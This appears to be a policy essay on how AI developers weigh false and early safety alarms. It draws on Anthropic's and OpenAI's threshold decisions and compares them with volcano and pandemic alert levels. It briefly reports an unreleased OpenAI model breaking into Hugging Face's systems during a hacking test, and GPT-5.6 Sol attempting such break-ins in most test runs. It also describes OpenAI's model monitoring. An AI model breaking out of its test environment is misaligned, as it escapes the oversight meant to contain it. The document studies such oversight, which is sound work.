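A false alarm wastes everything the company spent on safeguards, while an early alarm wastes mainly the cost of running them until they are needed. Suppose safeguards cost $60 million to build and $2 million a month to run. An alarm that comes six months early costs an extra $12 million, and the company also loses the use of the $60 million for those months. If the alarm is false and the company discovers this after six months, it has wasted $72 million.

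The difference between false and early alarms matters because the capability of the best AI models has only risen. A model that falls just short of a dangerous ability will probably have a successor that reaches it, so a false alarm caused by overestimating a model tends to turn into an early one. But if the developer was wrong to think the ability dangerous, the alarm is also false for every later model that has it.

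### When an alarm is worth acting on

Weather forecasters have a standard rule for deciding when to act on an uncertain warning. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on forecasting the weather with AI, traces it to work by Thompson in 1952 and Murphy in 1977. Suppose precautions cost C and would avert a loss L, and the probability of danger is p. Without precautions, the average loss is p × L. Precautions are cheaper on average when C is less than that, which means:

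act if p > C / L

L includes only the harm that the precautions would prevent. If they would prevent half the total harm, L is half that total, and the probability has to be twice as high as if they prevented all of it.

Suppose that one model generation in ten is dangerous, and that a test flags 95 percent of the dangerous generations and 30 percent of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 generations, it flags 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and 270 of the 900 safe ones, so only 95 of 365 alarms, or 26 percent, are true. If precautions do 5 percent as much harm as they would prevent in a dangerous generation, the developer should still act on every alarm, because 26 percent is far more than 5 percent. It can skip the precautions when there is no alarm, because only 5 of the other 635 generations, or 0.8 percent, are dangerous.

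The table compares this policy with three others, assuming a loss of 100 and precautions that cost 5. The stricter test catches only 80 percent of dangerous generations but flags just 5 percent of safe ones.

| Policy | Share of alarms that are true | Average cost per generation |
|---|---|---|
| Never take precautions | No alarms | 10 |
| Always take precautions | No alarms | 5 |
| Act on the first test | 26% | 2.3 |
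| Act on the stricter test | 64% | 2.6 |

The stricter test's alarms are correct much more often, but the test is worse overall because it misses four times as many dangerous generations. It becomes the better choice only if the burden of precautions exceeds about 6 percent of the loss. The share of false alarms is therefore a poor measure of whether a threshold is too low.

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for AI research automation. But if the possible harm is a catastrophe and the precaution is something like extra monitoring, C/L is probably far below 5 percent. That would justify acting on even less reliable alarms.

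### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that people respond to the tenth alarm as well as they did to the first. In the example, there is a 40 percent chance that the first three alarms are all false, and people who have seen three false alarms may ignore the fourth. If staff ignored just one alarm in twenty, the result would change, because losses under the first test would be 2.7 per generation, more than under a stricter test that everyone obeyed. Authorities that warn of volcanic eruptions and pandemics face the same problem.

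However, past false alarms are a poor guide to future ones when models keep improving. If half of all model generations were dangerous instead of a tenth, 76 percent of the first test's alarms would be true. Staff who had learned from earlier generations to distrust the test would then be ignoring alarms that were mostly true.

A developer that raises an alarm too early can also lose credibility with outsiders. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026, expects a long period in which a company can't show that the risk is low but also can't convince others that it is high (Karnofsky, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, 2026). He thinks that if a company stopped work on its own during that period, most people would see it as "crying wolf". They might then be slower to believe a later warning backed by better evidence.

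Precautions also use people and computers that safety research needs. According to Karnofsky, safety-minded employees often do much of the work that a safety policy creates, which can keep them from more important things. He also worries that Anthropic's efforts to prevent theft of its models led it to neglect many small, unglamorous security improvements. A pause can delay safety research more directly, because researchers need to run the models that the company has stopped using.

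### Anthropic's replication threshold

Anthropic's 2023 policy tied a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, to early signs that a model could copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic later explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. In October 2024 it concluded that these abilities, at the levels it had first considered, did not call for ASL-3. It reduced the threshold to a checkpoint, which would lead to more testing and faster preparation but not automatically require the safeguards.

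This threshold would have produced false alarms, not just early ones, because Anthropic says it had been wrong about what was dangerous. The changelog lists no model that had crossed the threshold, so Anthropic may have corrected it before it required anything beyond the testing.

One critic, in the discussion of *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, found it unsettling that the company had changed the threshold without explaining why. The criticism is partly fair, since Anthropic gave its conclusion but not its evidence. But the company still had a warning in place of the old threshold. Its new checkpoint was the same test of two-to-eight-hour software tasks that it used for AI R&D, and it considered passing that test a step towards replication too.

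### The safeguards of May 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with full ASL-3 safeguards, although it had not determined that the model needed them. People might use the model to help make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and Anthropic could no longer show that this risk was low enough. The company had begun preparing the safeguards before any model was known to need them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require them but that the company expected later models might.

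Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes more than 100 security controls. One requires two people to authorise access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Another limits how fast data can leave the company's secure systems, so that stealing something as large as a model would take a long time. To prevent misuse, Anthropic added classifiers, which are programs that check questions and answers and block dangerous ones. The classifiers used a moderate amount of extra computing and sometimes blocked harmless questions. Karnofsky says they also took a lot of coordinated work across many departments, including handling customer complaints and deciding who should be exempt.

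In February 2026 Anthropic described the cost to the company as reasonable but gave no figure. It still did not know whether Opus 4 had needed the safeguards. According to Karnofsky, after nine months Anthropic had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, even though it had supported a large randomised trial. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

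The alarm over Opus 4 may therefore have been true, early or false. If Opus 4 was safe without ASL-3 but a later model needed the same protection, Anthropic did not waste its work. Its policy of July 2026 still promises safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3.

It is less clear how much harm the safeguards would prevent. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* estimated that a determined person could get around the protections of basically any model with about ten hours of effort, which would hardly delay a serious weapons project. The commenter said they had thought about this for only about five hours. But if the safeguards prevented a tenth of the harm, the probability of danger would have to be ten times as high to justify them as if they prevented all of it. Karnofsky himself is unsure whether this part of the work was worth the effort.

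### OpenAI's Astra model

OpenAI's decision about Astra in August 2026 was more disruptive, but the company found out much sooner whether it had been right. Shortly before, during a test of its hacking skills, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then raised the alarm about Astra in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026). The company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking, but it had not established this.

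| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| August 7 | Announced that it could not rule out Critical, and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls |
| August 18 | Reported a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned training run and many Astra projects still on hold |
| August 28 | Restarted the large training run |
| September 1 | Confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level |
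| September 3 | Released GPT-6 Astra |

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety concerns. The Hugging Face incident had already prompted the two-week training pause, so the alarm about Astra caused only some of the disruption. If OpenAI had stopped all its research for two weeks while working at double the baseline pace, it would have lost about a month of progress at the baseline pace, but it stopped only part of its research.

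OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It moved safety and alignment work to the new secure systems first, so the paused projects evidently included some safety research.

OpenAI also began to monitor its models much more widely. It estimated that this added roughly 20 percent to the computing used to run the monitored models. The increase in the company's total computing is smaller. For example, if those models used a quarter of the total, monitoring would add 5 percent to it.

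When the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. This follows the cost-loss rule on a small scale, since interrupting a training run for a few hours does far less harm than another break-in.

Some of the burden fell on customers. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) warned users that the company's safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. OpenAI also restricted access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged this would keep some agencies and businesses from using the model to fix their own weaknesses.

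The confirmation came 25 days after the alarm. Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and turned them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. If OpenAI had waited for confirmation, it would have worked with a Critical model under weaker controls for those 25 days. Astra might not have done any harm in that time. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, it never tried to break into the surrounding systems, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its usual safeguards, tried to in 56 percent of cases.

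Alarms about AI R&D are likely to be harder to confirm than alarms about hacking. A working attack proves that a model can hack, but METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and still could not tell whether the pace of progress had doubled. A developer that acts early on AI R&D may have to keep its precautions in place for a long time without knowing whether it needs them, as Anthropic did with ASL-3.

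How much a developer loses by acting early depends mostly on what the alarm triggers. Suppose a developer starts monitoring like OpenAI's six months before its research pace doubles, and the monitoring uses 5 percent of its computing. Over those six months, it loses the equivalent of nine days of computing. If the alarm instead stopped all research until the danger arrived, the developer would lose the full six months.

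### Rivals who do not stop

Anthropic's main argument for dropping its promise to pause was that stopping alone could make the world less safe. It argued that the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and that responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research. It conceded that this situation had not arisen yet.

Competition affects both the cost of pausing (C) and the loss that a pause averts (L). Suppose C/L would be 5 percent if there were only one developer, so that a pause would be justified when the probability that an alarm is true exceeds 5 percent. If rivals account for two thirds of the danger and don't pause, the developer's pause averts only a third of the loss, and the required probability rises to 15 percent. An alarm that is true 26 percent of the time still justifies pausing. If losing its lead also doubles the developer's costs, the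 required probability rises to 30 percent, and the developer should carry on. If a pause would increase the total danger, as Anthropic fears, no probability would justify pausing.

The case against acting on early or false alarms is strongest when the response is a long pause. Karnofsky saw no plausible way for Anthropic to protect its models from state-backed thieves within about two years unless it paused development, possibly for years, or slowed it almost as much. The case is much weaker when the response is monitoring or better-isolated test systems, which a developer can add while most of its research continues.

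Anthropic promises to delay in two cases, both involving models that cross its automated R&D threshold. The first is when it has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic could hardly claim such evidence in late 2026, because OpenAI's newest model is rated High for self-improvement. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case that they have contained the risk. Anthropic would then delay until its own safety measures were at least as good. But it admits that it will often know too little about its competitors to tell whether either case applies.

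Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing about the change for the research organisation GovAI in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, agree that competition is a real problem. But they argue that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have pushed others towards a joint solution. They doubt that a report admitting to unacceptable risk would have the same effect if the company went ahead anyway. They also worry that other companies will use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

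Karnofsky thinks a lone pause would backfire in the current political climate, making Anthropic look deluded and helping its rivals raise money and recruit. He adds that a company in the lead is more believable when it proposes that everyone stop, because nobody can accuse it of trying to escape a race it is losing.

Both sides are predicting how other people would react, with little evidence to test their predictions. Karnofsky did not expect any leading company to slow down significantly by itself because of a safety policy. Six months later OpenAI did slow down, though perhaps not significantly. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had told the US government about the delay, so the decision at least got officials' attention. OpenAI still released Astra within a month of the alarm. This suggests that a developer can withstand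 a short, partial pause, but it doesn't help much in predicting the effect of a six-month pause.

A restriction puts a company at less of a competitive disadvantage when its competitors are restricted too. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, then lifted the restrictions about three weeks later. DW reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Anthropic's customers therefore could not all switch to OpenAI's latest model.

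### Changing a threshold after crossing it

The more an alarm disrupts a company's work, the more reason the company has to avoid raising it. Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had reached AI R&D-5 would have required a pause or slowdown unless the safeguards were ready. Karnofsky recalls "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgments, but he wanted a policy that would make it easier to be honest.

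Mowshowitz expects AI companies to change a threshold's definition whenever crossing it seems harmless. He also expects them to take precautions against a model that is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. He would still like companies to honour thresholds that seem mistaken, even if that means a real sacrifice, because a company in a hurry to release a model will always find reasons why a threshold should not count. He does not want to rule out loosening a rule, because companies would never write strict rules that they could not loosen, but he wants much better reasons for it when a decision is pending.

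The record so far is mixed. Anthropic downgraded its replication threshold and later dropped AI R&D-4. On July 8, 2026, it made its doubling threshold harder to meet. Its private figures implied an acceleration of 1.97 for a date one week later. There is no evidence that these figures prompted the change, which Anthropic attributed to a question that had come up in discussion, though the timing looks bad. Four months after the change, the company declared the harder threshold met. OpenAI began rewriting its framework as its models reached the Critical level, but Axios reported that the company was adding stronger monitoring and introducing safeguards earlier in development.

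In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic of Anthropic argued that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. The critic compared this to a website that promises never to share private messages and then rewrites its privacy policy. Karnofsky had already responded to this objection in his post, writing that changing the policy was far from easy, since he had first pushed for the new version a year earlier. That is a good answer for the rewrite as a whole, but Anthropic then changed the wording of its AI R&D threshold twice more by July 2026.

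A lack of visible harm is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. In the earlier example, 26 percent of alarms are true. Suppose a dangerous model has a 50 percent chance of causing visible harm within six months. If six months pass without visible harm, the probability that the model is dangerous falls only to 15 percent, three times the 5 percent level at which precautions are worthwhile. It would fall below 5 percent only if a dangerous model had at least an 85 percent chance of causing visible harm in that time. If the precautions work, even a very dangerous model may cause no visible harm, so a quiet period is not a good reason to remove them.

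## Alert levels for volcanoes and pandemics

Volcanologists and health officials use alert levels, which describe how threatening a situation looks without measuring its distance from a limit. Reactor engineers can subtract a margin from a known limit, but volcanologists have no known limit to start from. A volcano may shake for months and then go quiet, or erupt after a few days of weak signals, and its last large eruption may predate any records. Health officials have much the same problem with a new virus. Unlike AI developers, both groups have many past events to learn from.

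### The American scale for volcanoes

The US Geological Survey (USGS), which monitors the country's volcanoes, uses four alert levels. The Alaska Volcano Observatory's *Volcano alert-levels characterize conditions at U.S. volcanoes* defines them as follows.

| Level | State of the volcano |
|---|---|
| Normal | Typical background activity, no eruption |
| Advisory | Unrest above the known background level |
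| Watch | Heightened or escalating unrest with a greater chance of eruption, or an eruption that poses limited hazards |
| Warning | A hazardous eruption is imminent, under way or suspected |

The two lower levels have a second meaning when activity is falling. After a Watch or Warning, for example, Advisory means that activity has decreased significantly but scientists are still watching closely for a renewed increase.

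USGS (2006) bases its four volcano alert levels on the volcano's activity and intends them for people on the ground, while a separate colour code serves aircraft. None of the four definitions includes an instruction to evacuate, though scales in other countries sometimes do. *VALID*, a database kept by the international association of volcanologists (IAVCEI), covers 92 alert systems in 32 countries, and about 29 percent of them link higher levels to evacuations, closures or limits on land use.

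The American levels also don't predict when an eruption will happen, and the definition of Watch includes an uncertain time frame. The Alaska Volcano Observatory's 1997 yellow code meant that an eruption was possible in the next few weeks, but the system the observatory adopted in 2007 has no such time windows, according to *Alaska Volcano Observatory Alert and Forecasting Timeliness* (Cameron, Prejean and colleagues, 2018). Scientists in the Philippines had already learned how people misread such time windows.

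### Pinatubo, 1991

Nobody had monitored Mount Pinatubo before it began to steam and shake in the spring of 1991. Scientists from the Philippine volcano institute and the USGS dated charcoal from old deposits and found that large eruptions had occurred every 500 to 1,000 years, the most recent about 500 years earlier. In May they told officials that they didn't know whether or when the volcano would erupt, but that any eruption would almost certainly be big.

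*Eruption Hazard Assessments and Warnings*, by Punongbayan, Newhall and colleagues, describes the five-level scale that the team introduced on May 13. The table also lists when the team declared each level and the evacuation radius at the time.

| Level | Signs | Stated meaning | Declared | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low-level unrest | No eruption imminent | Not used before the eruption | – |
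| 2 | Moderate unrest, with evidence of magma | Could eventually lead to an eruption | May 13 | 10 km |
| 3 | High and increasing unrest | Eruption possible within 2 weeks if the trend continues | June 5 | 10 km |
| 4 | Intense unrest | Eruption possible within 24 hours | June 7 | 20 km on the west side |
| 5 | Eruption in progress | Eruption in progress | June 9 | 20 km, then 30 km on June 14 and 40 km on June 15 |

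The team used "possible within 24 hours" to describe the current unrest, which had reached a point where nobody could rule out an explosion within a day. Most people took it for a prediction. When 24 hours passed without an explosion, journalists complained that the scientists had been wrong, while one military commander thought he had 24 hours to evacuate his base. The first large explosions came on June 12, five days after level 4 was declared. In 1992 the team changed "2 weeks" to "days to weeks" and "24 hours" to "hours to days".

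The evacuation radius grew with the alert level at first but was never tied to it. By June 14 the level was at its maximum, so officials could respond to the growing eruption only by widening the zone. In December the institute lowered the alert to level 2 but kept people 10 km away, because rain was still setting off explosions in the hot deposits.

More than 60,000 people fled before the worst of the eruption on June 15, and Punongbayan and colleagues estimate that over 20,000 of them would certainly have died if they had stayed. The eruption killed 200 to 300 people, about 180 of them when roofs collapsed under wet ash. The scientists had forecast the ash but treated it as a nuisance.

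The warning came only just in time. On June 3 the team discussed raising the alert to level 3 but decided to wait for clearer signs. It was not confident that the volcano would erupt soon until June 6, six days before the first large explosions. The team raised the alert to level 5 on June 9 because of a mistaken report of a pyroclastic flow, a fast avalanche of hot ash and gas, and the mistake helped persuade more people to leave. It also helped that the activity escalated steadily and at about the right pace for people to react, as Richard Hoblitt, one of the scientists, told Live Science's *Pinatubo*. When unrest drags on, he said, people grow impatient and are less likely to listen.

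Punongbayan and colleagues later thought they should have worried less about overstating the hazard and more about speeding up preparations for evacuation. Their hazard map added a buffer of 1 to 2 km around the area that earlier flows had reached, but they later concluded that the largest eruptions in Pinatubo's history would have required 5 to 10 km.

The scale worked less well once the main danger had passed. In July 1992 a lava dome began to grow in the crater. This was technically an eruption, so the institute declared level 5 and kept the alert there for months, although residents could see nothing happening. The team thought this had probably cost it some of the credibility it had earned the year before. The revised scale reserves level 5 for hazardous explosive eruptions.

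### Guadeloupe and Nevado del Ruiz

On the Caribbean island of Guadeloupe, the authorities ordered a far more disruptive evacuation, but the disaster they feared never happened. The volcano La Soufrière exploded unexpectedly in July 1976 after a year of increasing earthquakes. A report of fresh volcanic glass in the ash suggested that new magma was near the surface, which would have made a devastating eruption more likely. The report was later found to be wrong, but at the time scientists were still arguing about it in public. On August 15 the authorities evacuated about 70,000 people, who stayed away for four to six months.

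The volcano produced 26 explosions of old, cold rock and ash and killed nobody. Komorowski, Hincks and colleagues (2015), in *Improving crisis decision-making at times of uncertain volcanic unrest (Guadeloupe, 1976)*, cite an estimate that the evacuation cost 60 percent of a year's economic output per head. The evacuation helped ruin the economy of Basse-Terre, the administrative capital, and some islanders still believe the authorities exaggerated the risk for political reasons.

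The evacuation may nevertheless have been the right decision. Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues (2014), in *Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77*, asked experts how strongly each kind of observation pointed to rising magma, and combined their answers in a statistical model. For the end of August 1976, the model gives a probability of about 40 percent for a magmatic eruption and 50 percent for no eruption. By the cost-loss rule, a 40 percent chance of a catastrophe justifies even a very expensive evacuation. But an estimate for August can't by itself justify keeping people away until winter. The island had no accepted emergency plan before the crisis, so officials had to improvise while the scientists disagreed.

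Nine years later, Colombian officials made the opposite mistake. Scientists had recognised that an eruption of Nevado del Ruiz could melt the snow on its summit and send mudflows into the towns below. The government became more active from September 1985, but it was unwilling to accept the economic and political damage of an early evacuation or a false alarm. The scientists couldn't say when the volcano would erupt, the hazard map was late, and officials were due to review the town of Armero's emergency plan on November 15. On November 13, a fairly small eruption sent mudflows down the valleys and killed about 23,000 people, many of them in Armero.

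The National Research Council's *The Warning Period* (1991) examines why the mudflows surprised so many people despite accurate risk assessments and intensive public education. Part of the reason is that officials hadn't made a decision because they were waiting for a degree of certainty that the scientists could have given them only at the last minute, if at all.

### How often the level rises before an eruption

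These cases are famous because they were extreme. *An analysis of the issuance of volcanic alert levels during volcanic crises* (Winson, Costa and colleagues, 2014) gives a more representative picture. It compares the start dates of 194 eruptions, at 60 volcanoes in 11 countries between 1990 and 2013, with the alert levels over the preceding 30 days.

| What happened to the alert level | Eruptions |
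|---|---|
| It rose in steps and was suitably high when the eruption began | 10 |
| It rose beforehand, but not to a high alert | 28 |
| It rose, then fell again before the eruption | 5 |
| It rose only after the eruption had begun | 76 |
| It never rose | 75 |

Only 38 of the 194 eruptions, just under 20 percent, began with the alert level raised. Observatories did better with large eruptions and with volcanoes that had been dormant for a long time, where rising magma has to break through rock and so causes more earthquakes. The alert level rose in time for 14 percent of eruptions at volcanoes with one or two nearby seismometers, compared with 43 percent at volcanoes with three or four seismometers and better measurements of gas and ground movement.

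A third of all the alerts, or about 59 by Winson and colleagues' figures, came during unrest that ended without an eruption. They count these alerts as appropriate because the volcano was restless, which brings the appropriate share to 55 percent. This is generous, since an observatory could improve its score by issuing more alerts that no eruption follows. Together with the 38 successes, observatories raised and kept up about 97 alerts in advance, and roughly four in ten of them preceded an eruption.

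Two other studies allow a similar calculation. Cameron and colleagues examined 53 Alaskan eruptions between 1989 and 2017. Takagi and Yamasato, in *Volcanic warnings based on appropriate evaluations of volcanic activities*, examined 69 periods of unrest in Japan between December 2007 and March 2025.

| Study | Eruptions that followed a warning | Warnings that an eruption followed |
|---|---|---|
| Winson and colleagues, 11 countries | 38 of 194 (20%) | 38 of about 97 (39%) |
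| Cameron and colleagues, Alaska | 9 of 53 (17%) | 9 of 32 (28%) |
| Takagi and Yamasato, Japan | 14 of 24 (58%) | 14 of 59 (24%) |

Takagi and Yamasato's score of 0.20 for Japan is not directly comparable with the 19 percent that Winson and colleagues found worldwide, although Takagi and Yamasato describe the two results as consistent. The Japanese score divides successful warnings by all successes, misses and false alarms, while the worldwide figure leaves out false alarms. When false alarms are left out of both, the share of eruptions that Japan warned of is about three times the worldwide share. About three in four of Japan's warnings were false alarms. The comparison is rough because the studies define a warning differently, but it suggests that Japan detects a larger share of its eruptions by accepting more false alarms.

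Suppose daily earthquakes peaked at 60, 70 and 30 before a volcano's last three eruptions. The Japan Meteorological Agency would raise the alert level at 30, even if the volcano had once had 40 in a day without erupting. The agency reviewed its criteria after Mount Ontake erupted in 2014 and killed 63 people. It had not raised the level before that eruption because the signs were weaker than those before the volcano's previous eruption, in 2007.

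Even a cautious rule fails when a volcano behaves in a new way. All five periods of typical unrest at Mount Asama between 2000 and 2018 came with eruptions, but in August 2019 the volcano erupted twice without any of the usual signs. Researchers later found a subtler pattern in the earthquake records, which they attribute to a partly blocked vent, and the agency added it to the criteria in 2024. The new rule would have given 75 hours' warning of the first eruption, but this is weak evidence for it because the researchers chose its values to fit the same two eruptions.

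Winson and colleagues advise observatories to raise alert levels more freely because they found 151 missed or late alerts and only 5 premature ones. Their argument would be stronger if they had weighed the cost of alerts that no eruption followed, but they leave that to each country. Most alerts cost far less than the evacuation of Guadeloupe, so the advice is probably sound for the lower levels.

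### The World Health Organization's six phases

The World Health Organization (WHO) had a six-phase scale for influenza when a new strain, commonly called swine flu, appeared in 2009.

| Phase | What defined it |
|---|---|
| 1 | No animal influenza virus known to have infected people |
| 2 | An animal virus has infected people |
| 3 | Scattered cases or small clusters, without enough spread between people to sustain an outbreak |
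| 4 | Spread between people that sustains outbreaks in a community |
| 5 | Such outbreaks in at least two countries of one WHO region |
| 6 | Such outbreaks in at least one country of another region as well |

WHO moved to phase 4 on April 27 and to phase 5 two days later. It declared phase 6, a pandemic, on June 11. The virus had met the definition, which was based only on how far a virus had spread and not on how ill it made people. Most patients recovered without treatment, and later estimates put deaths within the range of ordinary influenza seasons, although far more of the dead were under 65.

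The declaration was expensive because many governments had written national plans around the phases, and some had contracts that committed them to buy vaccine once WHO declared phase 6. At a meeting in May, several governments had urged WHO to consider severity before declaring that phase. Afterwards, critics in the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly and elsewhere accused WHO of exaggerating the danger and suspected that drug companies had influenced it. WHO had added to the suspicion by keeping the names of its emergency advisers secret and by removing from its website a description of pandemics as causing enormous numbers of deaths.

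An independent committee led by Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine, reviewed the episode and reported in 2011. It found no evidence of malfeasance, but it criticised the secrecy, the needless complexity of the phases and the lack of a consistent measure of severity. It also warned that the world was poorly prepared for a severe pandemic.

WHO replaced the six phases in 2013 with four broader ones, called interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition. These describe the global situation, and WHO now advises each country to base its measures on its own risk assessment. A country that the virus has not reached, or that finds the illness mild, can therefore accept that there is a pandemic without starting every measure in its plan.

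### A single emergency level, and a second one above it

WHO also has a legal instrument that covers all diseases, the "public health emergency of international concern". The head of WHO declares one, after hearing a committee of experts, when an extraordinary event puts other countries at risk and may need a coordinated response. For most of its history, the instrument had only one level.

This caused trouble in 2020, when the committee met on January 22 and 23 to discuss the new coronavirus in China and could not agree. Several members thought it was too early for a declaration, and the committee suggested that WHO consider an intermediate level of alert. WHO declared the emergency a week later, on January 30. By then, confirmed cases had risen from under 600 to nearly 8,000, partly because China was testing more people.

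The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the global response in 2021, concluded that WHO could have declared the emergency by January 22, about a week earlier than it did. But the panel found a longer delay after the declaration, which was the highest alarm available. Many governments lost a month or more because they waited through February to see what would happen. Some acted only after March 11, when WHO began to call the outbreak a pandemic, a word that had no legal force under the rules.

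In 2024 WHO's member states amended the rules to add a "pandemic emergency", with effect from September 2025. The term covers a communicable disease that is spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and disrupting societies, or is at high risk of doing so, and that needs a faster and broader international response. The words "high risk" allow WHO to act on a forecast, much as "expect" does in Anthropic's threshold. The new level sits above the existing emergency, whereas the committee of January 2020 had wanted one below it. The amendment may help with governments that ignore the first declaration, but it does little for experts who are unsure whether to declare an emergency at all.

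### Whether false alarms make people stop listening

Much of the best evidence on this question comes from storm warnings, which are frequent enough for researchers to compare places with many false alarms to places with few. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of past warnings had been false. Expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher in areas with a false-alarm rate one standard deviation above average.

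Trainor and colleagues, in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), similarly found that residents of counties with more false alarms were less likely to report taking protective action. But residents' estimates of their county's false-alarm rate bore little relation to the actual rate, so it isn't clear that they were consciously discounting the warnings. Some other difference between the counties may explain part of the effect.

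False alarms seem to matter less when people can see why they happened. Dow and Cutter, in *Crying Wolf* (1998), surveyed coastal residents in the Carolinas after two hurricanes threatened them within about two months in 1996. Earlier evacuation orders that turned out to be unnecessary had little influence on whether people left the next time. When a hurricane turns away at the last moment, people can still see that it was dangerous, which is harder with a tornado that nobody saw.

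In an experiment reported in LeClerc and Joslyn's *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, using advice that was sometimes wrong. Very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions, while lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference. Telling participants the probability of frost improved their decisions and made them more willing to follow the advice.

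The cry-wolf effect therefore appears to be real but moderate. Even a moderate effect can make a stricter test preferable, as in the previous section's example, but that example assumed that nobody tried to limit the damage from false alarms. An AI developer can probably tolerate more false alarms if it explains why it raised an alarm and how likely it thinks the danger is than if it announces only that it has crossed a threshold.

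A warning can also fail because it doesn't reach people in time. In *People's Response to Eruption Warning*, Tayag, Insauriga and colleagues surveyed 234 people around Pinatubo and found that 29 percent had learned of the danger only when they saw the first large explosions. Anthropic also risked not reaching people in time when it made its announcement in a share prospectus.

### Separating the hazard from the response

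AI developers could adopt both fields' practice of keeping the description of a hazard separate from the action it calls for. When a declaration automatically triggers a burdensome response, everyone who would bear the burden has a reason to dispute the evidence. Governments pressed WHO about phase 6 for this reason, and Karnofsky recalled similar pressure at Anthropic. A developer would find it easier to report promptly that "the pace has probably doubled" if doing so didn't automatically halt its own research.

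The danger of this separation is that an assessment may lead to no response. Officials in Colombia had a sound assessment and did not act on it in time. Anthropic's November declaration also came before the company had a finished response. Japan avoids this problem better than most countries. Local councils of officials and scientists agree in advance on what people should do at each level, and monitoring staff then set the level by published criteria. An AI developer could likewise publish a default response to each threshold and require its managers to explain any departure in writing.

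Developers also need rules for lowering an alert level. Pinatubo's original scale required a one-week wait before the alert could drop from level 4 to 3, and a 72-hour wait before it could drop from 3 to 2. Earthquakes often subside shortly before an eruption, when the magma has finished breaking rock, so a quiet spell may be the most dangerous time. The team later lengthened both waits to two weeks. Japan keeps Asama's alert up for about a month after the last warning sign, partly to avoid raising and lowering the level repeatedly.

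For AI, such a rule makes most sense with a threshold based on the pace of progress. Once a model can replace a junior researcher, its successors can too, but the pace of progress can fall again. It can also seem to fall when it hasn't, for example when a company spends several months on one large training run and has no new model to measure. A developer could decide, before the threshold is crossed, to keep its precautions until the pace has stayed below the threshold for two further model generations. The exact number of generations is a guess, but setting it in advance keeps the developer from choosing it to suit a product launch.

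Precise time windows like those used at Pinatubo can lead people to treat a forecast as wrong on the day the window expires, but a forecast without a date, like Anthropic's in November, is hard to check. The revised wording, "days to weeks", is a reasonable compromise. An AI forecast of "a doubling within three to nine months" would be specific enough for outsiders to judge later, but loose enough not to fail because a training run finished late.

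### No record of errors, and no independent observer

Winson and colleagues could count missed eruptions because eruptions happen often and leave evidence. No AI developer has yet passed the danger point, so nobody can calculate what share of dangerous accelerations a threshold would catch or how many of its alarms would be false.

Volcanologists have a method for volcanoes that nobody has seen erupt, which are about half of those for which Japan has set alert levels. The Japanese agency borrows criteria from a similar volcano if it can. Otherwise, it raises the first alert when unrest matches the highest level ever recorded there. Anthropic's threshold is also based on a record, but it requires progress twice as fast as the company's fastest extended progress without significant help from AI. Under the Japanese rule, the first alert would come as soon as progress matched the record. With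 measurements as uncertain as METR's, this would produce many false alarms, which would be tolerable only if the first response required few resources.

The other difference is who monitors the hazard. Volcanologists don't cause eruptions or profit when a volcano becomes more active. Even so, some people around Pinatubo suspected the scientists of serving American interests in negotiations over military bases. An AI developer produces the acceleration, profits from it, chooses how to measure it and decides when it has crossed the threshold. The closest parallel is a government that discovers an outbreak, because WHO depends heavily on its reports and reporting may bring travel bans and lost trade. International rules oblige governments to report and allow WHO to use other sources. METR's access to Anthropic served a similar purpose, but it depended on the company's consent.

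Unlike volcanologists, an AI developer can stop the process that creates the danger. An evacuation doesn't change the volcano, so people find out afterwards whether it was necessary. But if a developer slows its research after an alarm and no harm follows, nobody can tell whether the alarm was false or the slowdown worked. Apparent false alarms would accumulate even if every alarm had been justified.

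## Several lower thresholds instead of one

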